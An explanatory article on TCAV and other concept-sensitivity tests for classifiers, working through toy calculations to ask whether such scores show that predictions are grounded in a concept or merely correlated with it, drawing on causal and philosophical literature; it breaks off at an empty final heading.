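# Do concept-sensitivity tests show that a classifier's predictions are grounded in a concept, or only correlated with it?

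## How a concept-sensitivity test works

A concept-sensitivity test measures whether a trained classifier's output responds to a concept, meaning a property that people can name and illustrate with examples, such as "striped". The best known is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for image classifiers, and researchers have since applied it to classifiers of text and tabular data. For a classifier that recognises zebras and the concept "striped", TCAV returns a number between 0 and 1, which is roughly the share of zebra photographs for which shifting the network's internal activations slightly in a "striped" direction would raise the score for "zebra".

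A high number could mean that the network outputs "zebra" because of the stripes, or only that it responds to something that tends to appear with stripes in the pictures. How strongly the number supports the first reading depends on what the test uses to compute it.

### The classifier and its activations

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. An image classifier's input is a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue, and its list might include "zebra", "fire engine" and "dogsled".

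A neural network computes these scores in stages called layers. The first layer turns the pixels into a new list of numbers by multiplying, adding and applying a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative result with zero. Each later layer does the same to the output of the one before it. Training adjusts the multipliers, or weights, until the scores fit the labels on a large set of photographs. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the numbers that each layer computes, called its activations, vary from one photograph to the next. If a layer has m activations, they represent each photograph as a point in a space of m dimensions. In practice m is large. For example, a layer that outputs a 14-by-14 grid with 512 values at each position has 100,352 activations.

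The last layer outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a final formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The training labels include "zebra" but not "striped", so no activation is labeled as the amount of stripe in the picture, and someone has to find where the network represents stripes, if it does so at all.

The test also uses the gradient, which is a list of slopes that describe how a logit changes as each activation in a layer changes. For example, suppose a layer has two activations and the input is a photograph of a zebra. If raising the first activation by 0.01 raises the zebra logit by 0.02, the first slope is 2. If raising the second by 0.01 lowers the logit by 0.01, the second slope is −1. The gradient is then (2, −1). It describes the effect of tiny changes around this one photograph. The slopes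 will usually differ for another photograph because the later layers are nonlinear.

Before TCAV, a common way to explain an image classifier was the saliency map, which shows the slope of the logit with respect to each pixel as a picture, brightest where a small change to the pixel would move the logit most. Kim and colleagues objected that a saliency map covers only one photograph, so a person who wants to know about zebras in general has to look through many maps, and that the user can't choose which concepts the map picks up. The slides for Kim's conference talk, *Interpretability beyond feature attribution*, include a photograph, with a person in it, that a network classified as a cash machine. A viewer would like to know whether concepts such as "human", glasses or paper mattered, rather than individual pixels, and whether the answer holds for other cash machines too. The textbook *Trustworthy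 Machine Learning* (2023) motivates TCAV with the same questions.

### From examples to a direction

The analyst first chooses a layer and splits the network there into two functions. The first, f, maps a photograph x to the list of activations at that layer, f(x). The second, h, maps those activations to the zebra logit, h(f(x)).

Next the analyst collects a probe set of pictures that show the concept and pictures chosen at random. The striped pictures need not contain zebras or come from the network's training data. In one of their experiments, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept, from an image search engine. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports an average of about 50 examples per concept in Broden, a public collection of labelled textures, objects and colours that many TCAV studies use.

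The analyst runs both sets of pictures through f and trains a second, linear classifier on the resulting activations to separate striped pictures from random ones. Its boundary is flat, which means a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. The arrow at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector, or CAV. Analysts usually scale it to length 1 and write it v.

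Several kinds of linear classifier can be used. The original code defaults to a support vector machine, which fits a boundary with a wide margin on both sides, and logistic regression is a common alternative. The simplest method that Wenkmann and Garreau list subtracts the average activations of the random pictures from the average activations of the concept pictures, without fitting a boundary. Suppose that in the toy layer the striped pictures average (4, 5) and the random ones (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives v = (0.6, 0.8).

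The separation is seldom perfect. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) say in *Explaining Explainability* that these linear classifiers are usually 80 to 95 percent accurate, and their own experiments used only CAVs with at least 90 percent accuracy on held-out images. Accuracy also depends on the layer. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate throughout the network, while objects and people became easier in the later layers.

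So far, the calculation has used only the pictures and f, the layers before the cut. It has not used the zebra logit. A network could therefore have a clean "striped" direction in some layer that its later layers do not use, and the CAV could still be accurate. Kim and colleagues did check visually that CAVs match their labels, by sorting photographs according to how closely their activations lined up with a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. Only the next step, however, connects the direction to the prediction.

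### From a direction to a score

Concept sensitivity is the rate at which the logit changes when the activations move along the CAV. For a photograph x,

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where ∇h(f(x)) is the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the activations, and the dot means: multiply matching entries and add the products. The same quantity is a limit. Move the activations from f(x) to f(x) + εv, see how much the logit changes, divide by ε, and let ε shrink towards zero. Nobody paints stripes on the photograph or takes them off. The push happens inside the network, and it is as small as one likes.

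Here is the calculation for three zebra photographs, with v = (0.6, 0.8).

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | Calculation | Sensitivity S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 | −0.5 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 |

For the first photograph, a step of 0.01 along the CAV raises the zebra logit by about 0.004. For the second, the same step lowers it by 0.005. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs with positive sensitivity:

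TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

Two of the three are positive, so the score is 2/3.

The score uses only the signs of the sensitivities, not their sizes. If the three sensitivities had been 0.01, 0.01 and −5, the score would still be 2/3, even though the push would lower the logit on average, and by far more than it raises it in any one case. A score of 0.9 means that the slope is upward for nine zebra photographs in ten, however gentle the slope. It does not mean that stripes supply nine tenths of the evidence for "zebra", or that they contribute more than a concept with a score of 0.7. Kim and colleagues noted that one could use a measure that takes account of size, and the software library Captum offers one. Its tutorial on text classifiers, *TCAV NLP*, covers aggregation by sign and by magnitude.

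The neutral value is 0.5, which is also easy to misread. Wenkmann and Garreau give the usual interpretation, in which a score near 1 means the concept shifts the classification towards the class, a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect, and a score near 0 means it has a strong negative effect. "Strong" is an overstatement, since a score of 0 means only that every slope is negative, not that the slopes are steep. But they are right that an irrelevant concept should score near 0.5 rather than 0.

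Scores from many random CAVs average out at 0.5 because each CAV is trained to separate two batches of random pictures, and the order of the batches is arbitrary. Swapping them reverses the CAV's direction and changes the sign of every sensitivity, so a score of 0.8 becomes 0.2. Any single random CAV may still score far from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which the network has no nonlinearity after the chosen layer. The logit is then a fixed weighted sum of the activations, and its gradient is the same for every photograph. All the sensitivities for a given CAV are therefore equal, and its score is exactly 1 or exactly 0, whether it was trained on random pictures or on "striped". Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out of their tests. Since even a random CAV can score 1 in this case, there is good reason not to trust one impressive score from one CAV.

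### The significance test

Any set of pictures yields a CAV, even a meaningless set, so Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random pictures. Each run gives a TCAV score. A two-sided t-test then compares the average score with 0.5, dividing the difference by the standard error of the average. If the result is too large to attribute to chance, they count the concept as "related to the class prediction in a significant way". They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses tested. They set that number at 2, so a threshold of 0.05 would become 0.025.

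The repetition has a second use. Each draw of random pictures tilts the CAV a little, and averaging over runs steadies the score.

A concept can pass the significance test even when its average score is close to the neutral value of 0.5. Suppose 500 runs give an average score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The uncertainty of the average is 0.1 divided by the square root of 500, or about 0.0045, and the average is more than four times that distance from 0.5. The concept passes easily, though the slope is positive for only 52% of the photographs on average. With 30 runs and the same figures, it would fail. Passing is therefore evidence that the score is reliably above or below 0.5, and the strength of that evidence depends partly on the number of runs. The runs also differ only in their random pictures. In practice, as Nicolson and colleagues describe it, every run uses the same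 concept pictures, so a peculiarity of those pictures will appear in all 500 CAVs and look stable.

Later users have changed the details. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept and compare their scores with those of CAVs trained on random pictures, instead of with 0.5. They use Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts, and a threshold of 0.01. The average random score is usually very close to 0.5, so the choice of baseline seldom matters much. The plotting function in the method's published code, `plot_results()`, also compares concept scores with random ones. It uses a threshold of 0.05 and does not correct for multiple tests, so an analyst who tries twenty unrelated concepts in one layer should expect about one of them to pass by chance.

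### Relative concept vectors

CAVs for brown hair and black hair will point in similar directions, since both sets of pictures are full of hair, so separate scores for the two may reveal little about the effect of colour. Kim and colleagues proposed relative CAVs for overlapping concepts like these. The analyst drops the random pictures and trains the linear classifier to separate one concept from another, such as brown hair from black hair. With several related concepts, the analyst trains a classifier for each one against the rest, for instance separating striped pictures from a pool of dotted and meshed ones. The analyst then computes the sensitivities and the score as before.

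A relative CAV compares one concept with others, so its sensitivity score is also comparative. If the CAV points from "dotted and meshed" to "striped", a positive sensitivity means that moving away from dots and mesh and towards stripes raises the zebra logit. The score can be the same whether stripes raise the logit or dots lower it and stripes have no effect. This matters for the best-known results, because Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, including those on zebras and eye disease.

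### What the first experiments found

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They tested colours, textures, objects, gender and race as concepts, none of which was among the networks' output classes. They wrote that some results confirmed common-sense intuition, such as the importance of "red" for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. Other results confirmed their suspicion that the networks were sensitive to gender and race. The "female" concept was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the class "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to race.

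The zebra result also illustrates the significance test. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, which would have been hard to explain. Those CAVs failed the test and were discarded. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept. Textures such as stripes affected the scores in earlier layers, while the signal for race in the ping-pong class grew stronger towards the output.

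These findings are supported mostly by their plausibility. Nobody had an independent record of what GoogLeNet uses to recognise a zebra. The result matched people's expectation that stripes matter, but a method that picked up whatever usually accompanies zebras would have produced the same result. Kim and colleagues did run one check against an approximate ground truth, using images with captions written into them, but they ran it on other networks that they trained for the purpose.

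The medical case is closer to practical use. Diabetic retinopathy is a treatable disease of the retina that can cause blindness. The network under study graded photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage), with 85 percent accuracy according to Kim's slides. Doctors assign the grade by looking for particular signs, and Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts. For grade 4, the scores agreed with medical practice. They were high for signs that belong to the grade, such as the scars of laser treatment, and low for a sign that does not. (By the formula, a score well below 0.5 would mean that the sign counts against grade 4, not that it is irrelevant.) For grade 1, the mild form, the scores did not always agree with medical practice. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade had a relatively high score, which is consistent with the network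 often grading mild cases as 2. When the researchers showed the results to a medical expert, she said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight for grade 1.

Her response assumes that the score shows what causes the misgrading. Reducing the weight of a sign will correct the misgrading only if the network relies on the sign itself, and not on something else in the retina that tends to appear with it. Kim and colleagues did not report making this change and recounting the errors.

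The paper's wording is inconsistent on this point. The abstract describes the test as quantifying how far a concept "is important to a classification result", and the introduction refers to the "influence" of stripes on the zebra prediction. But the introduction's description of the significance test requires only that a CAV show "a significant and stable correlation" with an output class. Neither "influence" nor "correlation" fits the calculation very well. The slope of the logit along v is more than a correlation, because it describes what the later layers would do if the activations moved in that direction. The correlation enters earlier, when v is computed from the pictures, because the only justification for labelling v "striped" is that it separates one set of photographs from another.

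Presentations of TCAV for a wider public favored the causal reading. Kim's slides describe the stripes concept, which scored 0.9, as "important to zebra class", and describe TCAV as measuring a concept's importance "if and only if your network learned about" it. The page that accompanies the code, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, presents TCAV as a way to understand which signals a network uses for prediction. Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019) described Kim as developing a way to find out how much a concept "went into" a system's decision-making. But six months later, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), including Kim, wrote in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* that many existing explanation methods "rely solely on correlations" and can therefore mislead.

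## What it means for a prediction to be grounded in a concept

A prediction is grounded in a concept if the model makes it because of the concept itself, and not because of something that accompanies the concept. People usually want a concept-sensitivity test to establish this, and it is easy to confuse with weaker claims. For the zebra classifier and stripes, there are five claims to keep apart:

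1. A linear classifier can read the presence of stripes from the activations of some layer.
2. Stripes correlate with the output, so striped pictures tend to get higher zebra logits.
3. The output is locally sensitive to the "striped" CAV, so a tiny push along it raises the zebra logit.
4. Changing the stripes in a picture, and nothing else, changes the output.
5. The classifier outputs "zebra" because of the stripes.

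TCAV measures local sensitivity. Local sensitivity does not imply any of the other four claims without further assumptions, and most of those claims do not imply one another either.

The accuracy of a CAV for stripes is evidence only that stripes can be read from the activations, because the later layers may not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, makes the same point about linear classifiers of activations in general. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes the earlier technique of amnesic probing, in which researchers delete the information that a linear classifier has found and measure how the model's behaviour changes. How well the classifier had read a property did not reliably indicate how much the property mattered for the task.

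Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what a linear classifier can read from a network's activations and what affects the network's answer. They trained a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch, to count black squares and rectangles on a grid. In the last layers, a linear classifier could read the total count from the token of a single object with over 90 percent accuracy. But when Huang and Chang overwrote that token with its counterpart from an image with a different count, the network's answer stayed the same. In the middle layers, linear classifiers read the count poorly from the object tokens, yet overwriting a single object token could change the network's answer from 1 to 2.

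The result for the middle layers is harder to interpret because overwriting a token replaces everything in it. The experiment shows that the token matters, but not which part of its contents matters. The result for the last layers is clearer because if replacing the whole token changes nothing, the count stored in it has no effect on the answer, at least while the other tokens stay the same.

A concept's correlation with a classifier's output depends on the pictures as well as on the classifier. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs without a particular artifact, a microscope lens, then tested it with photographs of melanomas into which they had pasted one. As they raised the correlation between the lens and melanoma in the test photographs from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear classifier of the activations assigned more importance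 to the lens, up to 12 percent of the total for 18 concepts and classes. The skin-cancer classifier itself did not change. It could not have learned to use the lens as a shortcut, because no lens appeared in its training photographs, though an unfamiliar object might still disturb its output.

### Causes of the prediction and causes of the label

Asking why a classifier outputs "zebra" is different from asking what makes an animal a zebra. *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) illustrates the difference with a patient, Jack, whom a model unexpectedly diagnoses with a rare disease. When Jack asks why, he could be asking about the model, and the answer might be his recorded heart rate. He could also be asking about his body, where heart rate may be only a sign of an unobserved process that causes the disease. Watson argues that many disputes about explanation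 methods come from mixing up these two questions.

A classifier's prediction can depend on a cue that has nothing to do with the true label. According to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), Julia Winkler and colleagues at the University of Heidelberg found that ink markings on the skin raised a network's melanoma scores for harmless moles, which increased the rate of false alarms. A plausible explanation is that doctors tend to mark the moles that worry them, so ink and melanoma often appear together in the training photographs. Rane and colleagues cite similar cases in brain imaging, where models meant to detect disease can rely on a participant's sex or recruitment site.

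A cue can even affect the prediction and the outcome in opposite directions. Watson retells the case of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia, in which a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but doctors knew this and sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where fewer of them died. An explanation that named asthma would have been correct about the model, even if it seemed odd to a doctor.

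Researchers blur this difference by using "spurious" in two senses. They call a cue spurious when its link to the true label is accidental, as with ink, and an explanation spurious when it names a cue the model does not use. A test of grounding should flag the ink, because the prediction rests on it. So the plausibility of a result, which supported most of the first TCAV findings, is weak evidence that it is correct.

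### From concepts to images to outputs

Goyal and colleagues describe the classifier's situation with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect:

concepts → image → output

The concepts physically cause the image. A car in front of the camera, together with the light, the angle and the lens, determines the pixels. In symbols, I = g(C, other concepts, noise), where I is the image, C is the concept of interest, and g is the whole process that turns a scene into pixels. The output is f(I), where f now stands for the entire classifier, not only the layers before the cut.

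Researchers understand the second arrow much better than the first, because the second is a program they can run on any image. For photographs of streets, the first arrow includes traffic, weather and cameras, and nobody has a full account of it.

Concepts also tend to occur together. Goyal and colleagues imagine training photographs in which cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8, and a classifier that has learned to recognise bicycles without using cars. Photographs with cars will still get higher bicycle scores on average than those without, because more of them contain bicycles. The bicycle is a confounder, a factor linked to both the concept (the car) and the output, which makes the two correlate even though the concept has no effect. In Watson's medical example, all the men and none of the women take a drug, so any difference in health between the two groups could come from the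 drug or from sex. Assigning the drug at random would break the link between drug and sex.

The do-operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, distinguishes observing a concept from setting it. Conditioning on C = 1 selects the images that happen to contain the concept. The operation do(C = 1) sets the concept to "present" regardless of what would otherwise have determined it, leaves the other concepts and the noise as they were, and then produces the image.

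This assumes that one can change a concept by itself. As Goyal and colleagues note, that may fail when concepts exclude each other, such as "night" and "midday sun". The effect also depends on g. For example, one could add a car by pasting the same cut-out into every photograph or by having a real car drive past. A real car brings shadows and reflections, so the classifier may respond differently to it.

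### Two averages for a bar classifier

Goyal and colleagues compare two quantities. The first, ConExp (for conditional expectation), is the difference in average output between images that have the concept and images that do not:

ConExp = E[f | C = 1] − E[f | C = 0]

The second is the causal concept effect, or CaCE. It replaces selection with intervention:

CaCE = E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

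Medical statisticians know this quantity as the average treatment effect, with the concept as the treatment.

Consider 200 images, each showing a single bar, half of them horizontal and half vertical. The colours are lopsided:

| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 90 | 10 |
| Vertical | 10 | 90 |

Suppose a classifier uses only orientation, and outputs 1 for horizontal bars and 0 for vertical ones. Of the 100 red bars, 90 are horizontal, so the average output for red bars is 0.9. For green bars it is 0.1. ConExp for the concept "red" is the difference, 0.8. If we repaint all 200 bars red, half of them are still horizontal, so the average output is 0.5. If we repaint them all green, it is also 0.5. CaCE is therefore 0, as it should be for a classifier that does not use colour.

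A different classifier adds 0.7 for a horizontal bar and 0.3 for a red one. Its average output is 0.93 for red bars and 0.07 for green bars, so its ConExp is 0.86. Repainting a green bar red raises the output by only 0.3, which is the CaCE. The remaining 0.56 of the ConExp comes from orientation. The other classifier doesn't use colour at all, yet its ConExp is 0.80, so ConExp gives the two classifiers similar scores.

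The orientation classifier is simple enough to diagnose without repainting any bars. Among horizontal bars, red and green ones get the same output, and the same is true among vertical bars. Averaging the red-green differences within each orientation therefore gives 0, which is the correct effect of color. Statisticians call this adjusting for a confounder, and it works here because there is only one confounder and the analyst has recorded it. Goyal and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could list every confounder in natural photographs.

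Adjustment also requires images that break the correlation between colour and orientation, such as the 10 green horizontal bars. If every horizontal bar were red and every vertical bar green, a classifier that used only orientation and one that used only colour would give identical outputs on all 200 images. ConExp would be 1 for both, but CaCE would be 0 for the orientation classifier and 1 for the colour classifier. Detecting that difference would require images from outside the set.

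CaCE can also miss a concept's effect, because it is an average. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for red horizontal bars and green vertical bars, and 0 for the rest. Every output depends on colour, since repainting any bar in the other colour changes it. But changing green to red raises the output for horizontal bars and lowers it for vertical ones, so if the two are equally common, CaCE is 0. A nonzero CaCE therefore shows that the concept has an effect, but a CaCE of zero shows only that there is no effect on average.

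### Observation, intervention and counterfactuals

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the three levels of Pearl's ladder of causation to sort claims about model internals by the evidence each claim needs. Their running example is a language model that refuses some requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: certain activations predict refusal | One can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
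| Intervention: overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the one mechanism of refusal, or it will work on new prompts |
| Counterfactual: for one prompt that the model answered, different activations would have led it to refuse | The intervention would have caused refusal in this case | The same holds for other prompts |

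Their rule is that evidence from one level cannot by itself justify a claim at a higher level. A CAV's accuracy and ConExp are both observations. Showing that changing the stripes changes the output requires an intervention. The claim that a particular photograph was labeled "zebra" because of its stripes is counterfactual, since it concerns how the same photograph would have been labeled without them.

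Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Watson writes that counterfactuals can be "directly observed with the push of a button" if a model is fixed, involves no randomness and is free to use. For image classifiers and concepts, both have a point. We can observe what the classifier outputs for any second image, but it is harder to establish which second image counts as the same photograph without the stripes. Repainting settles this for a bar, but for a zebra someone has to decide whether the coat underneath is white, black or brown.

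Joshi and colleagues also checked how carefully researchers word their claims. They took 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models and compared the level that the wording suggests with the level that the method can reach. In 53.5 percent of cases the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supports. In 12.4 percent the gap was two levels, as when researchers train a linear classifier on activations and report that the model "encodes" a property. ("Influence", the word Kim and colleagues used for stripes and zebras, belongs to the middle level in this scheme.)

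These figures are rough because language models did the classification and agreed with one another only moderately, and because a hedge such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's assigned level. When Joshi and colleagues excluded gaps that rested only on conventional phrasing, the share fell to 47 percent. They present the share as a measure of how readers could misunderstand the papers, not of how many findings are wrong.

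### Whether a model has causes at all

All of this assumes that there are causes in a model. In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, the philosopher Buijsman argues that, strictly speaking, there are none. On this view, a trained classifier is a mathematical function, an abstract object in which nothing causes anything. When a computer runs the classifier, events in the chip cause other events, but an explanation of the classifier is not about the chip. The same classifier can run on many machines, and a fault in one of them is not a fault in the classifier.

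Watson takes the opposite position, arguing that all interpretable machine learning is causal. He draws on the philosopher James Woodward, for whom an explanation is causal if it identifies variables that bring about the outcome when set to certain values and would change it when set to others. To explain Jack's diagnosis, one can lower his recorded heart rate, leave his other data alone and run the model again. If the diagnosis disappears, heart rate was responsible for it.

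Buijsman would accept this procedure but object to calling it causal. The output still depends on the input, in that a different input could have led to a different output. Buijsman removes the word "cause" from Woodward's four conditions for an intervention and finds that a change to a model's input can satisfy all of them.

Without causes, an account of explanation needs another source of direction. Causes run one way, but one can often work backwards through an equation, and some explanation tools do this when they start from a desired output and compute the nearest input that would produce it. Buijsman takes the direction from the order of execution, since any machine that runs the classifier has to process the input before it can produce the output.

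Who is right matters little for concept-sensitivity tests. If we replace "causes" with "determines", the orientation classifier still has a ConExp of 0.8 and a CaCE of 0, and only the CaCE describes what its output depends on. Buijsman's argument also applies only to the arrow from image to output, not to the arrow from concepts to image, which involves paint, light and cameras and is causal on any account.

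### Whether TCAV is merely correlational

Goyal and colleagues call TCAV "correlation-based". Joshi and colleagues place it with linear classifiers of activations, on the lowest level of the ladder. Kim and colleagues, who introduced TCAV, instead describe it as "a type of global perturbation method" because it pushes data points towards a concept.

The charge is wrong as a description of the calculation. The sensitivity for one photograph involves no comparison with other photographs, so confounding cannot arise at that step. Joshi and colleagues themselves count adding a vector to the activations, known as steering, as an intervention. The slope describes the effect of steering when the added vector is very small.

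They treat gradients as observations because nobody intervenes on the process that generated the data, but nobody does so in steering either. They are also inconsistent about deleting a feature from an input. They count comparing the output with and without the feature as observation for one input, but as intervention when they average the comparison over many inputs.

Correlation affects only whether the vector represents the concept it is named after, but that can make the score badly misleading. Suppose a layer has two activations for each bar. The first is 1 for horizontal and 0 for vertical, and the second is 1 for red and 0 for green. The later layers use only the first, so the gradient of the "horizontal" logit is (1, 0) for every bar. An analyst computes a CAV for "red" from the lopsided set of 200 bars by subtracting the green bars' average activations from the red bars'. The red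 bars average (0.9, 1) and the green bars (0.1, 0), so the difference is (0.8, 1), or about (0.62, 0.78) when scaled to length 1. The sensitivity is 0.62 for every bar, so the TCAV score for "red" is 1, the maximum, even though the classifier does not use colour.

The derivative in this example is correct. Pushing the activations along the vector raises the logit because the vector points partly towards "horizontal", so it is a mistake to label the vector "red". If the analyst had used equal numbers of red and green bars in each orientation, the CAV would have been (0, 1) and the sensitivity 0. Goyal and colleagues found a high TCAV score for colour in a network that had learned not to use colour. A CAV tilted in this way would explain their result, though they only guess at the reason.

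The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the same problem for one kind of CAV. When a concept's labels correlate with the features that determine the class, the vector points towards a mixture of the concept and those features. The usual precaution is to take the pictures with and without the concept from a single class, so that class features do not differ between the two sets.

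Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction about steering. If adding a vector reliably makes a model more polite, the vector can be used to control its behaviour. Claiming that the model itself uses the vector to represent politeness requires further evidence, ideally a demonstration that the network's internal steps match those of a simpler causal model (causal abstraction).

### From sensitivity to grounding

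An analyst needs an argument to conclude from a TCAV score that a prediction is grounded in a concept. For example, the argument could start from the finding that the zebra logit rises along the CAV learned from striped pictures for most zebra photographs.

Premise 1: The example pictures pick out stripes, and not some other property that they share.

Premise 2: The direction learned from these pictures isolates stripes from other concepts in the activations.

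Premise 3: The logit's response to a nudge along this direction matches its response to a change of the stripes in the picture.

Premise 4: If stripes have an effect on the output, the prediction is grounded in them.

Conclusion: The classifier's "zebra" predictions are grounded in stripes.

The significance test supports only the starting point, since a vector with the wrong name can still give a stable score.

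The lopsided bars violate the first premise because the red examples differ from the green ones in orientation as well as colour. Joshi and colleagues point out that, with language models, if the honest texts are also the formal ones, the data fit the label "formality" as well as "honesty". They conclude that a label applies to a direction only relative to the examples used for the comparison. The second premise can fail even with flawless examples, because a layer may represent two concepts along overlapping directions.

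A small gap between directions can matter a great deal for the third premise. With the CAV v = (0.6, 0.8), the zebra photograph with gradient (2, −1) had a sensitivity of 0.4. Suppose that strengthening the stripes in the photograph shifts the activations in the direction (1, 3), which is about 18 degrees from v. The slope in that direction is negative, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1, so stronger stripes lower the logit.

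Even if the directions agree exactly, the effect of a tiny nudge may not predict the effect of the much larger change in the concept. A logit can be flat around a photograph and drop sharply further away, so removing the stripes can have a large effect even when the sensitivity is zero.

The fourth premise is about what "because" means. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a logit of 14 for "zebra" and 8 for "horse", the next highest. Removing the stripes lowers the zebra logit to 13 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The stripes affect the logit, but the classifier would have output "zebra" without them. Whether it output "zebra" because of the stripes depends on whether a cause has to be necessary for the outcome, has to be sufficient for it, or only has to contribute to it.

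## Whether a set of examples fixes which concept is tested

The argument for grounding assumes that the example pictures pick out stripes and not something else they share. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that a set of examples cannot guarantee this because it leaves the meaning of the concept open.

### Extension and meaning

Räz, a philosopher of science, distinguishes a concept's extension from its meaning, following the logician Gottlob Frege. The extension is the collection of things that fall under the concept. The meaning includes what follows from falling under it, for example that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs and fur. Two concepts can have the same extension but different meanings. The standard example in philosophy is "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys", which apply to the same animals as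 far as anyone knows. A TCAV user supplies only a tiny sample of a concept's extension, such as 50 pictures of striped things.

Räz's main example comes from network dissection, a method that matches single units of a network to concepts. It finds the image regions a unit responds to most strongly and compares them with regions labelled with concepts from a fixed list. Researchers used it to argue that a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars had also learned the concept "aeroplane".

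If the right concept is missing from the list, the method returns the best match among the concepts that are there. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made this "bad lot" argument against believing the best available explanation, since the best of a bad lot may still be false. People could drop the list and look at the regions themselves, but a person might see an aeroplane in a region while the unit may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and both descriptions fit. Räz calls this a version of the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of reference. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "attached rabbit parts", and pointing at more rabbits will not decide between them.

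The two readings are easier to separate for the aeroplane than for the rabbit. Every rabbit comes with attached rabbit parts, but some shiny tubes, such as pipelines, are not aeroplanes, and some aeroplanes have dull paint. Pictures of both would help to tell the readings apart. Räz accepts that TCAV reduces the problem because users choose their own examples, with no limit in principle on their number or variety. But users have to think of examples such as the pipeline before they can include them. If an analyst tests "striped", "dotted" and "zigzagged" and "striped" scores highest, it is only the best of those three, and all three may be poor candidates.

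For a CAV computed by subtracting averages, one can write out what the pictures determine. Suppose, as a simplification, that each property adds its own fixed vector to a picture's activations. The CAV is then a sum of these vectors. The weight of each is the share of concept pictures with the property minus the share of comparison pictures with it. For an imaginary probe set for "aeroplane", the weights might be:

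| Property | Concept pictures | Comparison pictures | Weight in the CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Shiny tube | 90% | 5% | 0.85 |
| Open sky | 80% | 40% | 0.40 |

The name "aeroplane" describes only part of this vector. Suppose the layer represents only shiny tubes, not aeroplanes. A linear classifier can still sort 90 percent of the aeroplane pictures and 95 percent of the others correctly. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 92.5 percent, near the top of the 80 to 95 percent range that Nicolson and colleagues give as typical.

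### Combining methods and building artificial data

Räz suggests checking TCAV against other methods, such as feature visualization, which generates an artificial image that activates a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. If both methods detect aeroplanes, the result is less likely to come from an error peculiar to one of them. This strategy, called robustness analysis, comes from population biology and relies on agreement between methods whose flaws are independent.

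The lies are probably not independent here. Räz thinks they are because feature visualization depends on optimisation and TCAV does not, but most CAVs also come from an optimisation, which fits a boundary between two sets of activations. More importantly for this question, both methods rely on a person to name what images show. Someone who mistakes shiny tubes for aeroplanes in photographs may do the same with a generated image. Räz grants that feature visualization has its own problem of indeterminacy and that agreement between methods is never absolute confirmation.

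The other suggestion is to build artificial datasets with labels for the parts and textures in each image as well as its class. Researchers can then vary tubes and aeroplanes independently and check whether TCAV recovers a concept they put there themselves. Nicolson and colleagues later did this with simple coloured shapes. Räz points to physics, where simulated data have let researchers check whether networks respect properties such as the conservation of energy.

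Artificial data give far more control than an image search, but only over the properties that somebody decided to vary. Räz expects a principled system of labels to be hard to find. Testing a method also differs from testing a particular CAV. If TCAV mislabels a direction in a network trained on artificial shapes, the method has a fault, but getting every shape right would not show an analyst with 50 photographs of aeroplanes whether those photographs pick out aeroplanes or tubes.

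### Proxies for concepts

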